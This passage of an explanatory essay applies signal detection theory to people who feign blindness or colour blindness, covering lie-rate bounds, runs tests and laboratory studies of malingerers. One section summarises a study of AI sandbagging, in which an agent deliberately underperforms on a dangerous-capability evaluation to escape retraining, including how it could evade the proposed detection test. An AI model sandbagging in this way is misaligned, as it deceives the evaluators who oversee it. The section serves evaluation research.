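| True d′ | Lie rate that yields an observed d′ of 0.88 |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0 |
| 1 | .05 |
| 2 | .25 |
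| 3 | .30 |
| 4 | .32 |
| Perfect knowledge | .33 |

A longer test wouldn't help him choose between the rows, because they all predict exactly the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. More trials would only make the estimates of those two rates more precise. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable. By Landy's count of degrees of freedom, two observed rates are just enough to fix d′ and c, and the lie rate is a third unknown.

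Even if the examiner knew independently that the lie rate q was between .20 and .30, the woman's true d′ could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.9. The range is this wide because all the rows from d′ = 2 upwards have lie rates within a few hundredths of each other. People with excellent or perfect sight answer correctly almost every time when they are honest, so almost all their errors are lies.

A person's answers limit how often she can have lied at random. If her honest answers are better than guesses and her observed d′ is positive, reversing a random share q of them means she will say "yes" and "no" at least that often on each kind of trial. So q can't exceed the smallest of her four observed response rates. In the example that is .33, which is the lie rate in the bottom row. A woman with H = .95 and F = .05 can have lied at random on at most about 5 percent of the trials, which leaves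 little room for doubt about her honesty, at least as far as random lying goes.

### The minimum that no liar can get below

By lying at random or using several cut-offs, the first woman can reach any point in the lens-shaped region described earlier, but no method of lying can take her outside it. This region is the set of all pairs (F, H) that a responder can attain with given evidence, and it lies between the responder's best possible ROC curve and the reflection of that curve through the centre of the square. It is called the Neyman-Pearson region, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved the central result about it in 1933. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) study it in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, though they plot misses instead of hits, which turns the picture upside down.

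The first two of the proof's four steps follow the argument in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Binary hypothesis testing*, and the last two apply that argument to d′.

1. Choose any positive number k and give each answering rule a score of H − kF. Saying "yes" on evidence x adds to this score if x is more than k times as probable on a lit trial as on an unlit one, and otherwise it adds nothing or subtracts. The rule with the highest score therefore says "yes" exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds k. No other rule can beat it, however devious.
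2. Take any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. Its hit rate can't be higher, because its score would then be higher too. So for every false-alarm rate, a likelihood-ratio rule gives the highest possible hit rate, and these highest points together form the best ROC curve. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
3. In the standard model, with normal distributions and equal variances, a likelihood-ratio rule is the same as a single criterion on x. The best curve then has the equation z(H) = z(F) + true d′. Since no rule gets above this curve, z(H) − z(F) is at most true d′ for every rule. But z(H) − z(F) is observed d′.
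4. Now suppose that some rule had an observed d′ lower than minus true d′. Reversing all of its answers would change H to 1 − H and F to 1 − F, which flips the sign of observed d′. The reversed rule would have an observed d′ greater than true d′, and step 3 rules that out.

Taken together, steps 3 and 4 say that, apart from sampling error,

|observed d′| ≤ true d′

So if the first woman, whose true d′ is 2, has a false-alarm rate of .16, she can produce any hit rate from about .001 to .84 but none outside that range.

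Research on data privacy uses the same inequality. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, consider an attacker who sees a statistic with random noise added, such as a group's average cholesterol level, and tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. If the noise is normal, the attacker must distinguish two normal distributions with equal variances. The distance between their means in standard deviations, which Dong and colleagues call μ, is d′. They describe a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private, because at 3 an attacker can keep both kinds of error down to 7 percent. Their attacker tries to answer correctly, whereas a liar has the same kind of evidence and deliberately does worse with it.

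Dong and colleagues also prove, more generally, that processing evidence, with or without added randomness, can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Every form of lying processes the evidence before it reaches the examiner, so lying can remove information about the lamp but cannot add any.

A liar's observed d′ therefore neither estimates her true d′ nor sets an upper limit on it. But if it differs reliably from zero in either direction, its absolute value is a lower bound on her true d′. Suppose a claimant who says he is blind has a hit rate of .30 and a false-alarm rate of .60 over a long test. His observed d′ is −0.78, so his true d′ is at least 0.78 and may be far higher.

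A d′ near zero is consistent with either good or poor sight, because anyone can produce it by answering at random. The examiner can rule out only the combination of good sight and honest answers.

Collecting confidence ratings would not give the examiner a higher minimum against a skilful enough liar. Dong and colleagues quote a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that is a converse to their own result about processing. If one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as a second pair at every false-alarm rate, then some randomised procedure turns the first pair into the second. A woman with a true d′ of 2 can therefore imitate an honest woman with a true d′ of 0.88 in every respect, including her ratings. When the evidence is normally distributed, she can do this by adding random noise to her evidence on each trial, with a standard deviation about twice that of the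 evidence, and then responding honestly to the result. Few people could do this accurately in their heads, but a computer program could, and its ratings would not reveal that it had better evidence than it used.

### How far the minimum can be trusted

The minimum applies to long-run rates, and the rates observed in a short test can differ from those by chance. Miller (1996) shows how to calculate the exact probability of each possible value of d′ from the probabilities of each number of hits and false alarms. By a rougher approximation, a blind man who tosses a coin on each of 100 lit and 100 unlit trials will have an observed d′ between about −0.35 and +0.35 about 95 percent of the time, so a value of 0.2 from such a test is no evidence of sight. A value of 0.88 from the same test is clear evidence of some ability, though after allowing for chance we should put the minimum nearer 0.5 than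 0.88.

At the other extreme, the length of the test limits how high the minimum can go. If the man with the pension reverses every answer, his hit rate is 0 and his false-alarm rate is 1, so d′ is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the most common remedy, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that kind. His observed d′ is then −5.15. With ten times as many trials and the same eyesight, it would be −6.58. The examiner should therefore conclude that the man sees very well but give little weight to the exact figure.

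The inequality for d′ also depends on equal variances. In the earlier example of a signal distribution three times as wide as the noise distribution, an honest woman who says "yes" only when x is above 3 has H = .37 and F = .001, so her observed d′ is about 2.7. If she moves her criterion to 4, her observed d′ rises to about 3.3, and it keeps rising without limit as she becomes stricter. So in this case a large observed d′ partly reflects a strict criterion and isn't a lower bound on anything useful.

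An examiner who is unsure about the distributions can use the plain difference between H and F instead. The simplest of Mullhaupt and Peng's bounds, which was already well known, limits this difference for distributions of any shape. The limit is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of evidence values. It is .57 for the woman with the wide signal distribution, so her H − F stays between −.57 and .57 whether she answers honestly or lies.

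This bound is easiest to use when lit and unlit trials are equally common, because the share of correct answers is then (1 + H − F)/2. Anyone who gets 30 percent right in the long run must have evidence good enough to get at least 70 percent right, because reversing every answer would give 70 percent, whether or not the evidence is normally distributed.

The minimum measures the responder's information about the lamp, whatever its source. If the lamp clicks when it comes on, a blind man with good hearing can have a large d′, positive or negative, so the examiner must make sure that sight is the only possible source. The examiner also cannot infer motive from the minimum, because a man who confuses the two buttons reveals that he can see just as one who deliberately reverses his answers does.

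### Responders who change their strategy during the test

A liar can change her rule for answering partway through a test. She might answer honestly for fifty trials, begin to worry that she is doing too well, and then give mostly wrong answers. Even then, her observed d′ can't exceed her true d′, as long as the examiner chooses what to present on each trial by a fresh coin toss.

The argument relies on the set of attainable pairs being convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set is convex because tossing a weighted coin to choose between two rules is itself a rule. Its hit rate is a weighted average of the two rules' hit rates, and its false-alarm rate is the same weighted average of their false-alarm rates. The formula for random lying is one example, where the two rules are the honest one and its reversal.

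On trial 180, the woman's rule may depend on everything that has happened so far, including her earlier answers and how anxious they have made her. But she can't predict from this history whether the lamp will be lit, because a fresh toss decides that. Given her history, she applies some rule to fresh evidence, and that rule's hit and false-alarm rates lie within the attainable set. The same is true of every other trial. Since each trial is as likely as any other to be lit, her rates for the whole test are, apart from sampling error, the plain averages of the rates of her 200 rules. An average of points in a convex set stays in the set, so the minimum still holds.

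Shifting the criterion during a test can still lower the observed d′, even if every answer is honest. A woman with a true d′ of 2 whose criterion c is 0 for half the test and −1 for the other half has an average hit rate of .91 and an average false-alarm rate of .33, which give an observed d′ of 1.78.

The coin tosses are essential. Suppose the examiner lights the lamp on 80 of the first 100 trials and on 20 of the second 100, and a blind man finds out. If he says "yes" throughout the first half and "no" throughout the second, he has H = .80, F = .20 and an observed d′ of 1.68. If he reversed his answers, he would get −1.68. On each trial he follows the same rule whether or not the lamp is lit, but lit trials are concentrated in the half where he says "yes", so H and F no longer average his rules with the same weights.

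A subtler problem arises when the examiner fixes the total in advance, with exactly 100 lit trials out of 200 in random order. If he also tells the man after each trial whether he was right, the man can keep count and always guess the state that has more trials left. A blind man who does this will get about 108 right on average instead of 100. Without feedback, a blind man has nothing to count. A sighted man can count the flashes and gain a little, but only because he sees them. Choosing the state on each trial by an independent coin toss removes the problem, though the numbers of lit and unlit trials will rarely be exactly equal.

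### Information in the answers and information in the eyes

One defense of the plain reading of d′ is that d′ was only meant to describe the answers. Suppose a ship's lookout has a true d′ of 2 and reverses a quarter of his reports at random. The captain, who can't see for himself, acts on each report as he hears it. He will do exactly as well as he would with an honest lookout whose d′ was 0.88. Even if he learns that a quarter of the reports are false, he can't tell which ones, so the right d′ for his purposes is 0.88, not 2.

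An observed d′ does describe how well a reader can separate the two kinds of trial by taking the answers at face value. But it depends on the lookout's honesty as well as his eyesight, and a doctor deciding whether he needs glasses wants to know about his eyesight alone. If the lookout stops lying, his observed d′ will rise from 0.88 to 2 with no improvement in his sight. An examiner who had attributed the 0.88 to weak eyes would not have predicted this change.

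The defence also holds only if the answers are taken at face value. If the lookout reverses every report, a captain who believes him will be wrong 84 percent of the time, while one who knows about the reversal gets the full benefit of a d′ of 2. So observed d′ measures only what a reader gets from the answers by taking each "yes" as a yes, which isn't always all the information in them.

Privacy researchers deliberately create a gap between what a data holder knows and what it reveals. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that when a data holder adds normal noise to a statistic before publishing it, one number, μ, fully captures how much privacy the noise provides. A hospital publishing its patients' average cholesterol level may add enough noise to make μ very small, so that outsiders can hardly tell whether any particular patient is in the data. But μ measures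 only how much the published figure reveals, so a small μ doesn't imply that the hospital, which still has every patient's record, knows little about its patients.

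## Theory: strategies that change from trial to trial

A liar who needs a believable total has a reason to keep count. Suppose the examiner gives the man with the pension 100 trials of the lamp test and will accept that he is blind if he gets between 40 and 60 right. The man sees every flash, so he always knows his score. If he has 60 right after 99 trials, he must get the last one wrong. If he has 39 right, he must get it right, and if he has 50, the last answer makes no difference.

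We can write this in general form. Let W(s, r) be his chance of finishing in the accepted range when he has s right answers and r trials still to come. On the current trial, a right answer is worth more to him than a wrong one by

W(s + 1, r) − W(s, r)

and this difference may be positive, zero or negative, depending on s and r. An honest woman who earns a dollar for each right answer always gains exactly one dollar by being right, so her count is irrelevant to her next answer. A single table of payoffs describes her incentives for the whole test. The man would need a new table for every combination of score and trials remaining.

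Instead of counting, he could toss a coin on every trial, which would put him in the accepted range about 96.5 percent of the time. Counting removes the remaining risk of falling outside it, but only if he knows which of his answers are right. The first woman, whose true d′ is 2, gets 16 percent of her honest answers wrong without knowing which. If she tells exactly 50 lies in 100 trials, her score will average 50 with a standard deviation of about 3.7.

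### What pooling does to d′

A tally-keeper violates both stationarity and trial independence, but either condition can fail without the other. A woman who decides in advance to answer honestly for the first half of the test and reverse every answer in the second half violates only stationarity, because her rule depends on the trial number and not on earlier trials. A blind man who picks his first answer by coin toss and then repeats his previous answer 70 percent of the time violates only independence. Before the test begins, every trial has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", but someone who has heard his last answer can predict the next one better than chance.

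The table shows how pooling the two halves of a test affects d′ when the responder behaved differently in each half. The true d′ is 2 in every row except the last, where the woman tires and her true d′ falls to 1.

| First half, then second half | First half: H, F | Second half: H, F | Pooled H, F | Pooled d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, then reversed | .84, .16 | .16, .84 | .50, .50 | 0 |
| Honest, criterion −1, then +1 | .98, .50 | .50, .02 | .74, .26 | 1.28 |
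| Honest, criterion −3, then +3 | 1.00, .98 | .02, .00 | .51, .49 | 0.06 |
| Honest, then honest but tired | .84, .16 | .69, .31 | .77, .23 | 1.45 |

In the first row, the observed d′ is +2 in one half and −2 in the other, so the pooled d′ is 0. In the second row, d′ is 2 in both halves, but the pooled value is 1.28. The third row shows that a large enough shift in an honest criterion can bring the pooled d′ almost to zero. The shift can't make the pooled d′ negative, because each honest half has a hit rate at least as high as its false-alarm rate, and so do the averages. The pooled point can fall below the diagonal only if some answers are reversed.

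This holds as long as lit and unlit trials are equally common in both halves. If they are not, even an honest woman can have a negative pooled d′. The blind man who knew when the lamp would mostly be lit could produce a large pooled d′ for the same reason.

An examiner who suspects a change of strategy can calculate d′ for each half or quarter separately. That would expose the woman in the first row, but not someone who lies on every second trial, because her d′ is near zero in every long stretch of the test. The examiner would have to compare odd trials with even ones, and if he tries enough groupings, he will find one that looks suspicious by chance. Hidden-state models, which estimate from the answers when the strategy changed, are a more disciplined way to search.

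### Scores that are too steady

The usual error bars on a test score assume independent trials. On 100 two-choice trials, a guesser's score averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and it falls between 48 and 52 about 38 percent of the time. But suppose the man with the pension comes back for ten sessions and scores in that range every time. A guesser would do that about 7 times in 100,000.

Each session has a d′ close to zero, as a blind man's would, so no single session shows that he can see. The ten together are good evidence that he can, because a blind man has no way of making his scores so steady. If a separate coin toss decides on each trial whether the lamp is lit, each of the blind man's answers has an even chance of being right, whatever pattern he follows. His score therefore has a standard deviation of 5, even if his answers depend on one another. To keep it closer to 50, he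 would need to know something about which answers were right.

It also matters whether the examiner tosses a coin for each trial or fixes the number of lit trials in advance. If the examiner lights the lamp on exactly 50 of the 100 trials, a blind man who always says "no" scores exactly 50 in every session. A guesser who says "yes" k times then has a score with a standard deviation of √(k(100 − k)/99), which is about 5 when k is 50 but only about 3 when k is 10.

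A careful liar can avoid suspiciously steady scores by tossing a coin on each trial, or by randomly picking a new target score for each session. Steady scores are therefore a sign of crude tally-keeping, but scores that vary normally don't prove that someone is blind.

Honest changes in ability usually have the opposite effect, making scores vary more than the error bars allow for. Suppose a woman with weak sight gets 80 percent right on good days and 60 percent on bad days, and has equally many of each. Her average is 70 percent. If the examiner tests her on only one day, his estimate will be off by about ten points, and even 10,000 trials that day wouldn't correct it. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann (2011), in *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, studied this problem with simulated observers whose behaviour changed for reasons such as learning, fatigue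 or wandering attention. The standard confidence intervals could be too narrow, and collecting more trials didn't fix this. They propose an adjustment that widens the intervals and works almost regardless of the number of trials or the type of change.

### Counting alternations

The order of the answers can also contain evidence that the totals lack. The simplest way to use this evidence is a runs test. A run is an unbroken series of the same answer, so "yes, yes, no, yes" contains three runs. The number of runs is one more than the number of alternations, which are places where an answer differs from the one before it.

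To see how many alternations we should expect by chance, suppose someone decides n answers by tossing a fair coin. There are n − 1 pairs of neighbouring answers. Whatever has come before, the next toss has an even chance of differing from the last one, so counting alternations is like counting heads in n − 1 further tosses. The average number is (n − 1)/2 and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/2. If a proportion r of the pairs are alternations, the distance from the average in standard deviations is

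z = (2r − 1) · √(n − 1)

An alternation rate of 60 percent gives z = 1.99 on a test of 100 trials, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same rate on 20 trials gives z = 0.87, well below that threshold. Many clinical tests are short, so an examiner may need to combine sessions. Ten sessions of 20 trials contain 190 pairs of consecutive trials, and a 60 percent rate over those pairs gives z = 2.76.

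The formula assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Someone who says "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times in a random order will alternate about 42 times on average, so comparing him with a fair coin would make him look unusually repetitive. The corrected average is 2ab/n instead of (n − 1)/2, where a and b are the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and the standard deviation changes to match.

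The test is promising because people are poor at imitating coin tosses. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, review evidence that people who try to produce random sequences usually alternate too often. People also judge sequences with too many alternations to be the most random, so a liar who checked his own answers would probably find nothing wrong with them. *Not That Bad After All* adds that the proportion of heads in invented coin tosses is too close to one half. It attributes both errors to people trying to produce a typical-looking sequence within the limits of short-term memory. Its 398 participants alternated even more when they guessed the outcomes of tosses than when they invented them, and guessing is closer to what a person does in the lamp test.

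But a blind man who guesses honestly may also alternate too often, for the same reasons. A high rate of alternation between "yes" and "no" suggests that a person made up the answers without relying much on the lamp, but it doesn't show whether he could see it. An examiner should therefore compare the suspect with honest guessers rather than with coin flips, and experiments are needed to measure how far feigners differ from honest guessers.

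The same test works better on the sequence of right and wrong answers. For a blind man, this sequence behaves like tosses of a fair coin even if he says "yes, no, yes, no" throughout, because a fair coin controls the lamp. Alternating too often between right and wrong would require knowing whether the lamp was lit. A tally-keeper tends to do this, since he follows right answers with wrong ones to bring his score back to its target. If he gets the next trial right 60 percent of the time after an error and 40 percent of the time after a success, he alternates at a rate of 60 percent, and the standard deviation of his score over 100 trials falls from 5 to about 4.1. He could avoid the excess alternations by answering at random until the last few trials and correcting his score only then, but his totals would still vary too little.

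### Why honest answers depend on earlier ones

An examiner who finds that an examinee's answers depend on each other must still consider honest explanations, since honest examinees' criteria also drift. Benjamin, Diaz and Wee (2009), in *Signal detection with criterion noise*, say that the condition of a stationary criterion is "rarely, if ever, met". Keeping a criterion in mind requires memory, and they argue that its position varies from one trial to the next.

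They model the wobble as random noise added to the criterion. If σ is its standard deviation, measured in the same units as d′, the equal-variance model gives

observed d′ = true d′ / √(1 + σ²)

A woman with a true d′ of 2 and a criterion as variable as her evidence (σ = 1) has an observed d′ of 1.41. σ would have to be almost 4 to reduce her observed d′ to 0.5, and no amount of criterion noise can make it negative. But moderate criterion noise is hard to detect. A noisy criterion and noisy evidence have the same effect on the ROC curve when the variances are equal, so we can't tell from the curve alone which is responsible.

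To separate the two, Benjamin and colleagues had 19 students study a long list of words and then judge sets of one, two or four words. Each set was entirely old or entirely new, and the students judged it as a whole. The peculiarities of individual words should partly cancel out in a larger set, but the noise in the criterion should stay the same because each set gets only one judgment. If the words were the only source of noise, sensitivity should double between one word and four. It rose only from 0.64 to 1.10, on a version of d′ that allows for unequal variances. After comparing several models, they concluded that criterion noise was not trivial.

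A confidence scale with more steps requires people to remember more criteria, and each criterion adds noise. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which measured memory was best with yes/no answers, worse with a four-point scale, and worst with an eight-point scale. Someone whose confidence ratings suggest slightly less sensitivity than their yes/no answers may therefore be honest.

Criterion noise is random, but honest observers also shift their criteria in response to earlier trials. Treisman and Williams (1984), in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*, describe an experiment by Howarth and Bulmer in which participants watched for a faint flash. The flash was equally bright on every trial, and its brightness was set so that participants saw it about half the time. They were more likely to say "yes" if they had just said "yes". This could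 have been because the eye's sensitivity varied over time. To test this, Howarth and Bulmer occasionally left out the flash for three trials, which produced three "no" answers without a drop in sensitivity. Participants were then just as likely to say "no" on the next trial as they were after three "no" answers when the flash had been shown. The earlier answers, or not having seen a flash, seemed to shift the criterion.

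Treisman and Williams explain such results with a theory in which each relevant past event leaves a memory trace that moves the criterion. A long-term process sets the criterion's starting value, and two short-term processes then adjust it. One follows changes in how likely a signal seems to be, and the other keeps the criterion where the answers are most informative. These shifts don't require an intention to deceive. If signals come in clusters, as they often do outside the laboratory, it makes sense to expect another soon after the first.

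*Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014) measured the size of these effects by reanalysing 187,051 trials from 22 observers in four experiments on sight and hearing. Fründ and colleagues fitted a model in which the previous seven stimuli and answers could shift the observer's bias, and compared its fit with the fit to the same trials in shuffled order. Earlier trials had a significant influence on 19 of the 22 observers. On hard trials, where observers got between 55 and 75 percent right, history accounted for 13.7 percent of the variance in the quantity on which the model based its decisions, and for one observer it accounted for 48.2 percent. On easier trials the average was 1.4 percent. Removing the influence of history lowered the estimated thresholds, the signal strengths needed for 85 percent correct answers, by about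 3 percent.

Honest observers' answers often depend on earlier trials, but this reduces sensitivity only slightly. The dependence also fades when the stimulus is clear, whereas the man with the pension sees every flash clearly and still lets his count decide his answer. For honest history effects to explain his near-chance score, he would have to behave quite unlike these observers.

The direction of the dependence is less helpful, because observers with no motive to fail sometimes alternate too. Treisman and Williams report that people in detection experiments usually repeat their answers, whereas made-up sequences alternate too much. But in one of the four experiments that Fründ and colleagues reanalysed, on detecting small increases in brightness, the observers tended to switch answers from trial to trial. The sequence of right and wrong answers is again more informative. Fatigue, learning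 and lapses of attention cluster errors. If a woman gets 90 percent right in the first half of a test and 60 percent in the second, she switches between right and wrong on about 33 percent of consecutive pairs of trials, compared with 37.5 percent if the same errors came in random order. A tally-keeper who corrects as he goes switches more often than random order would predict.

Atkinson, a psychologist at Stanford, proposed an early model of such changes, in which a person's sensitivity could change systematically while a separate learning process altered the decision rule from trial to trial. The model predicts both the overall rates and the order of answers, and he considered the predictions about order particularly important for testing it. Very different processes can produce the same overall rates, and the order of answers usually distinguishes them.

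### An agent with a score to stay under

The models of honest observers assume that a person influenced by earlier trials is still trying to answer correctly. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) model a responder who tracks the running total for strategic reasons. They study sandbagging, an AI model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. For example, a developer might test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and retrain or withhold it if it does too well.

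The mathematics comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In an ordinary survival bandit, the game stops if the total reward falls too low. In Dyer and colleagues' version, it stops if the total gets too high. The evaluation consists of T tasks, and a higher score on a task means a more dangerous performance. They assume the agent wants high scores for their own sake. If its running total h reaches a threshold h*, it loses everything it has gained and gets nothing more. If it stays below the threshold until the end, it can act without supervision for another T′ steps and can earn μ, the average reward of its most dangerous action, on each step.

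Dyer and colleagues first prove that the value of the agent's position during the evaluation is the sum of two parts:

expected reward from the rest of the evaluation + chance of surviving it · T′μ

The second part gives the agent a reason to hold back. They then derive a condition under which it will choose the safest action, meaning the one most likely to keep it below the threshold. Rearranged slightly, the condition is

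β · (h + T′μ) ≥ ε

Here h + T′μ is what the agent stands to lose: its gains so far plus its expected gains after the evaluation. β is the smallest amount by which the safest action improves the agent's chance of survival over any other action. ε is an upper limit on how much more another action could earn during the evaluation, counting only cases where the agent survives. So the agent holds back when the expected loss it avoids is at least as large as the reward it might give up. A long period of freedom after the evaluation makes this more likely.

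The proof assumes that one action is clearly the safest when the total is near the threshold. Dyer and colleagues show that this assumption can always be met if the lowest possible score is zero and one action is the most likely to score zero. However, they show this only for totals so close to the threshold that any score above zero would cross it. The evidence for behaviour further from the threshold comes from their numerical examples.

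In those examples the agent has five actions and each task has six possible scores, from 0 for a totally safe response to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. The strongest action averages 78.4 points and the weakest 2.4. We can use these figures to work out a simple case. Suppose the threshold is 200, one task remains, and the agent will have 100 free steps if it survives. If its total is 100, even a score of 90 is safe, so it uses its strongest action. If its total is 130, a score of 70 or 90 would end the game. The strongest action then gives it a 15 percent chance of survival and the weakest gives it 98 percent. It can expect about 7,840 points from the free steps if it survives, so it picks the weakest. Only the total differs between the two cases, not the task or the agent's ability.

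Dyer and colleagues computed the best strategy for a whole evaluation of 50 tasks. With a lenient threshold of 1,000, the agent used its strongest action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then switched to a mixture of weaker ones. With a threshold of 200, it turned to the weakest action sooner and relied on it more. A tally-keeper in the lamp test might similarly start well and then make a suspicious run of errors.

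They also propose a statistical test that uses only the sequence of scores. It compares the sequence's probability under two hypotheses, that the agent is sandbagging optimally and that it is honestly incompetent and uses the weakest action every time. The ratio of the two probabilities is a likelihood ratio, as in signal detection theory, but here the evidence is the agent's entire record. Sandbagging is the null hypothesis, so the significance level is the probability of wrongly clearing a sandbagger. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of these two hypotheses at the same significance level is more likely to clear an honestly incompetent agent.

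Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 records under each hypothesis, varying the threshold and the number of free steps the agent expected. With a threshold of 500, the test distinguished the hypotheses almost perfectly, even when the agent expected 10²⁰⁰ free steps. With a threshold of 100, the test was almost useless once the agent expected just 100 free steps. The lower threshold allows at most one extremely dangerous response in the whole evaluation, so the agent has little choice but to behave like an incompetent one. They therefore suggest that evaluators keep models from learning how strict the threshold is, or how long they might later act without supervision.

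I would be cautious about applying the test to real models, since the two hypotheses leave out so much.

A real model of middling ability would fit neither, and Dyer and colleagues did not simulate one. High scores followed by low ones could also come from an evaluation whose tasks get harder, but the calculation does not include this possibility. It also assumes that the agent knows the rules and the likely scores of each action, and that it follows the best strategy exactly.

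Dyer and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might realise that this strategy lets the test detect it, and sandbag in a less detectable way. It could, for instance, give up the early high scores and use its weakest action from the start, which would make its record identical to the incompetent agent's. They ran all their experiments on simulated bandits, so their results don't show whether any language model keeps such a running total, or whether the test would catch one that did.

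## Laboratory experiments with people told to feign

Dyer and colleagues' simulated agents followed the best strategy that a computer could find. People who fail a test on purpose have to invent a strategy themselves, often within a few minutes. Psychologists study these strategies by asking healthy volunteers to feign impairment. The main strength of these experiments is that the experimenter knows the volunteers have the ability they are hiding, and so can measure how far observed d′ falls short of true d′. An examiner in a pension case has only the answers and must infer the claimant's eyesight from them.

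Experimenters establish the feigners' true ability in two ways. Some also test the feigners when they are answering honestly, which measures each person's ability. Others assign volunteers, usually at random, to feign or to do their best, and assume that the feigners could have done as well as the honest group. This second method can estimate the feigners' average ability but not the ability of any individual feigner.

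### Pretending to be colour-blind

Orthey and colleagues used the first method in an experiment on faked red/green colour blindness. They showed 84 students a text styled as a Wikipedia page, which explained that red and green both look grey to people with the condition. They also warned the students that tests would check whether their colour blindness was genuine. In the main test, a red and a green rectangle appeared side by side 100 times, with the green one on a random side, and the students had to click the green one.

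Afterwards the researchers told the students to stop pretending and gave them 20 more trials. Nobody made a mistake. On a trial with two options, an honest responder compares two pieces of evidence and picks the stronger, so the formula for sensitivity becomes

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

If a student answers all 20 trials correctly, we can be 95 percent confident that the student's d′ is at least 1.5. Together, the 73 students in the final analysis made no errors in 1,460 honest trials, which suggests an average error rate below about 0.2 percent and a d′ above 4.

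Orthey and colleagues excluded five students who ignored the instructions and six who reported a strategy other than mixing right and wrong answers. They wanted to study only the feigners whom a check for below-chance scores would not detect.

For 37 of the 73 students, the rectangles were always solid. For the other 36, the opacity varied from solid down to 10 percent. The researchers assumed that people with normal sight could still tell the colours apart at 10 percent, but they did not check this, because all the honest trials used solid colours. Fading makes the task look harder. It doesn't affect somebody who can't tell red from green, since he is guessing anyway, but a feigner may think it should matter and adjust his answers.

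The researchers compared the students with 10,000 computer-generated guessers, 5,000 for each version of the test, who had an even chance of being right on every trial. They then drew ROC curves, which describe the examiner's performance, not the students'. In these curves, a hit is a feigner whom the examiner flags, and a false alarm is a guesser whom the examiner flags. A criterion with an area under the curve of .50 separates feigners from guessers no better than chance.

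| Criterion | Area, solid colours (95% interval) | Area, varying opacity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Total correct | .53 (.42 to .63) | .39 (.28 to .51) |
| Runs test | .69 (.57 to .81) | .58 (.47 to .69) |
| Link between opacity and right answers | – | .70 (.61 to .79) |

The first result is unsurprising, because all 73 students were trying to score in the middle. The .39 is odder, because the researchers counted low totals as suspicious, and it implies that the feigners who saw faded colours tended to get more right than the guessers did. Flagging low scores would have done slightly worse than a coin toss. The interval reaches .51, though, so this may be chance.

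The runs test, which looks for too many alternations between right and wrong answers, separated feigners from guessers when the colours were solid, but much less well than earlier research on invented sequences would predict. The area under the ROC curve was .69, whereas it would have been about .92 if the students had alternated at the usual rate of about 60 percent. An area of .69 corresponds to a rate of only about 54 percent, assuming both groups' scores were normally distributed and equally spread out. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 5 percent of guessers, the test would catch about one feigner in six.

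For the third criterion, the researchers scored each student by the p-value of the correlation between the opacity of the rectangles and the correctness of the answers. Ten of the 36 students had a significant correlation, compared with 5 percent of the guessers. Six of the ten were right more often when the colours were strong, and four when they were faint. The two groups evidently had opposite ideas of how a colour-blind person would behave, but both patterns distinguished them from guessers, whose accuracy doesn't depend on opacity.

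Orthey and colleagues suggest that the runs test may have done worse with varying opacity because the fading was so conspicuous that feigners matched their answers to it instead of thinking about how often to alternate. This fits their finding that the runs test became less accurate, and the opacity criterion more accurate, as they included more of the 100 trials in the analysis. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the drop from .69 to .58 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be a chance difference between two groups of fewer than 40 people.

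I also doubt that the simulated guessers represent people with real colour blindness well. Pure green on a computer monitor is much brighter than pure red, so some colour-blind people could probably find the green rectangle by its brightness. The guessers have no information at all, which makes them the right comparison for the theory but perhaps not for clinical use.

### Comply, avoid or mix

In their other experiments, Orthey and his co-workers asked feigners afterwards what they had done and sorted the replies into three strategies. Some people comply with the instructions and pick the right answers, others avoid the right answers, and the rest mix right and wrong answers in the hope of scoring at chance. The researchers number these strategies from 0 to 2, following cognitive hierarchy theory, which describes how many steps ahead a player thinks in a game. People who avoid the right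 answers assume that the test detects those who know them, while people who mix their answers assume that it detects those who avoid the right ones.

Fewer than about 5 percent of feigners complied, roughly 40 to 45 percent avoided and 45 to 50 percent mixed. Avoiding is close to full reversal, while mixing is lying on about half the trials. The traditional rule, which flags scores below chance, should therefore catch most avoiders and few mixers. In laboratory studies it has detected 40 to 60 percent of feigners overall, and it clears about 95 percent of people who don't know the answers.

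Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2018), in *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing*, break such a rate down by strategy. Among 25 liars who knew nothing about how the test worked, 2 complied, 10 avoided and 13 mixed. The rule caught 9 of the 10 avoiders and 3 of the 13 mixers, for a total of 12 of the 25 liars (48 percent). The researchers suspect that the 3 mixers changed strategy too late, after giving too many wrong answers.

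A better statistical test of the total would hardly raise this rate, since someone who carefully mixes right and wrong answers gets the same total as someone who guesses. In his thesis, *Response strategies of instructed malingerers during forced choice testing*, Orthey (2019) suggests either getting more people to avoid the right answers or finding criteria that detect deliberate randomising.

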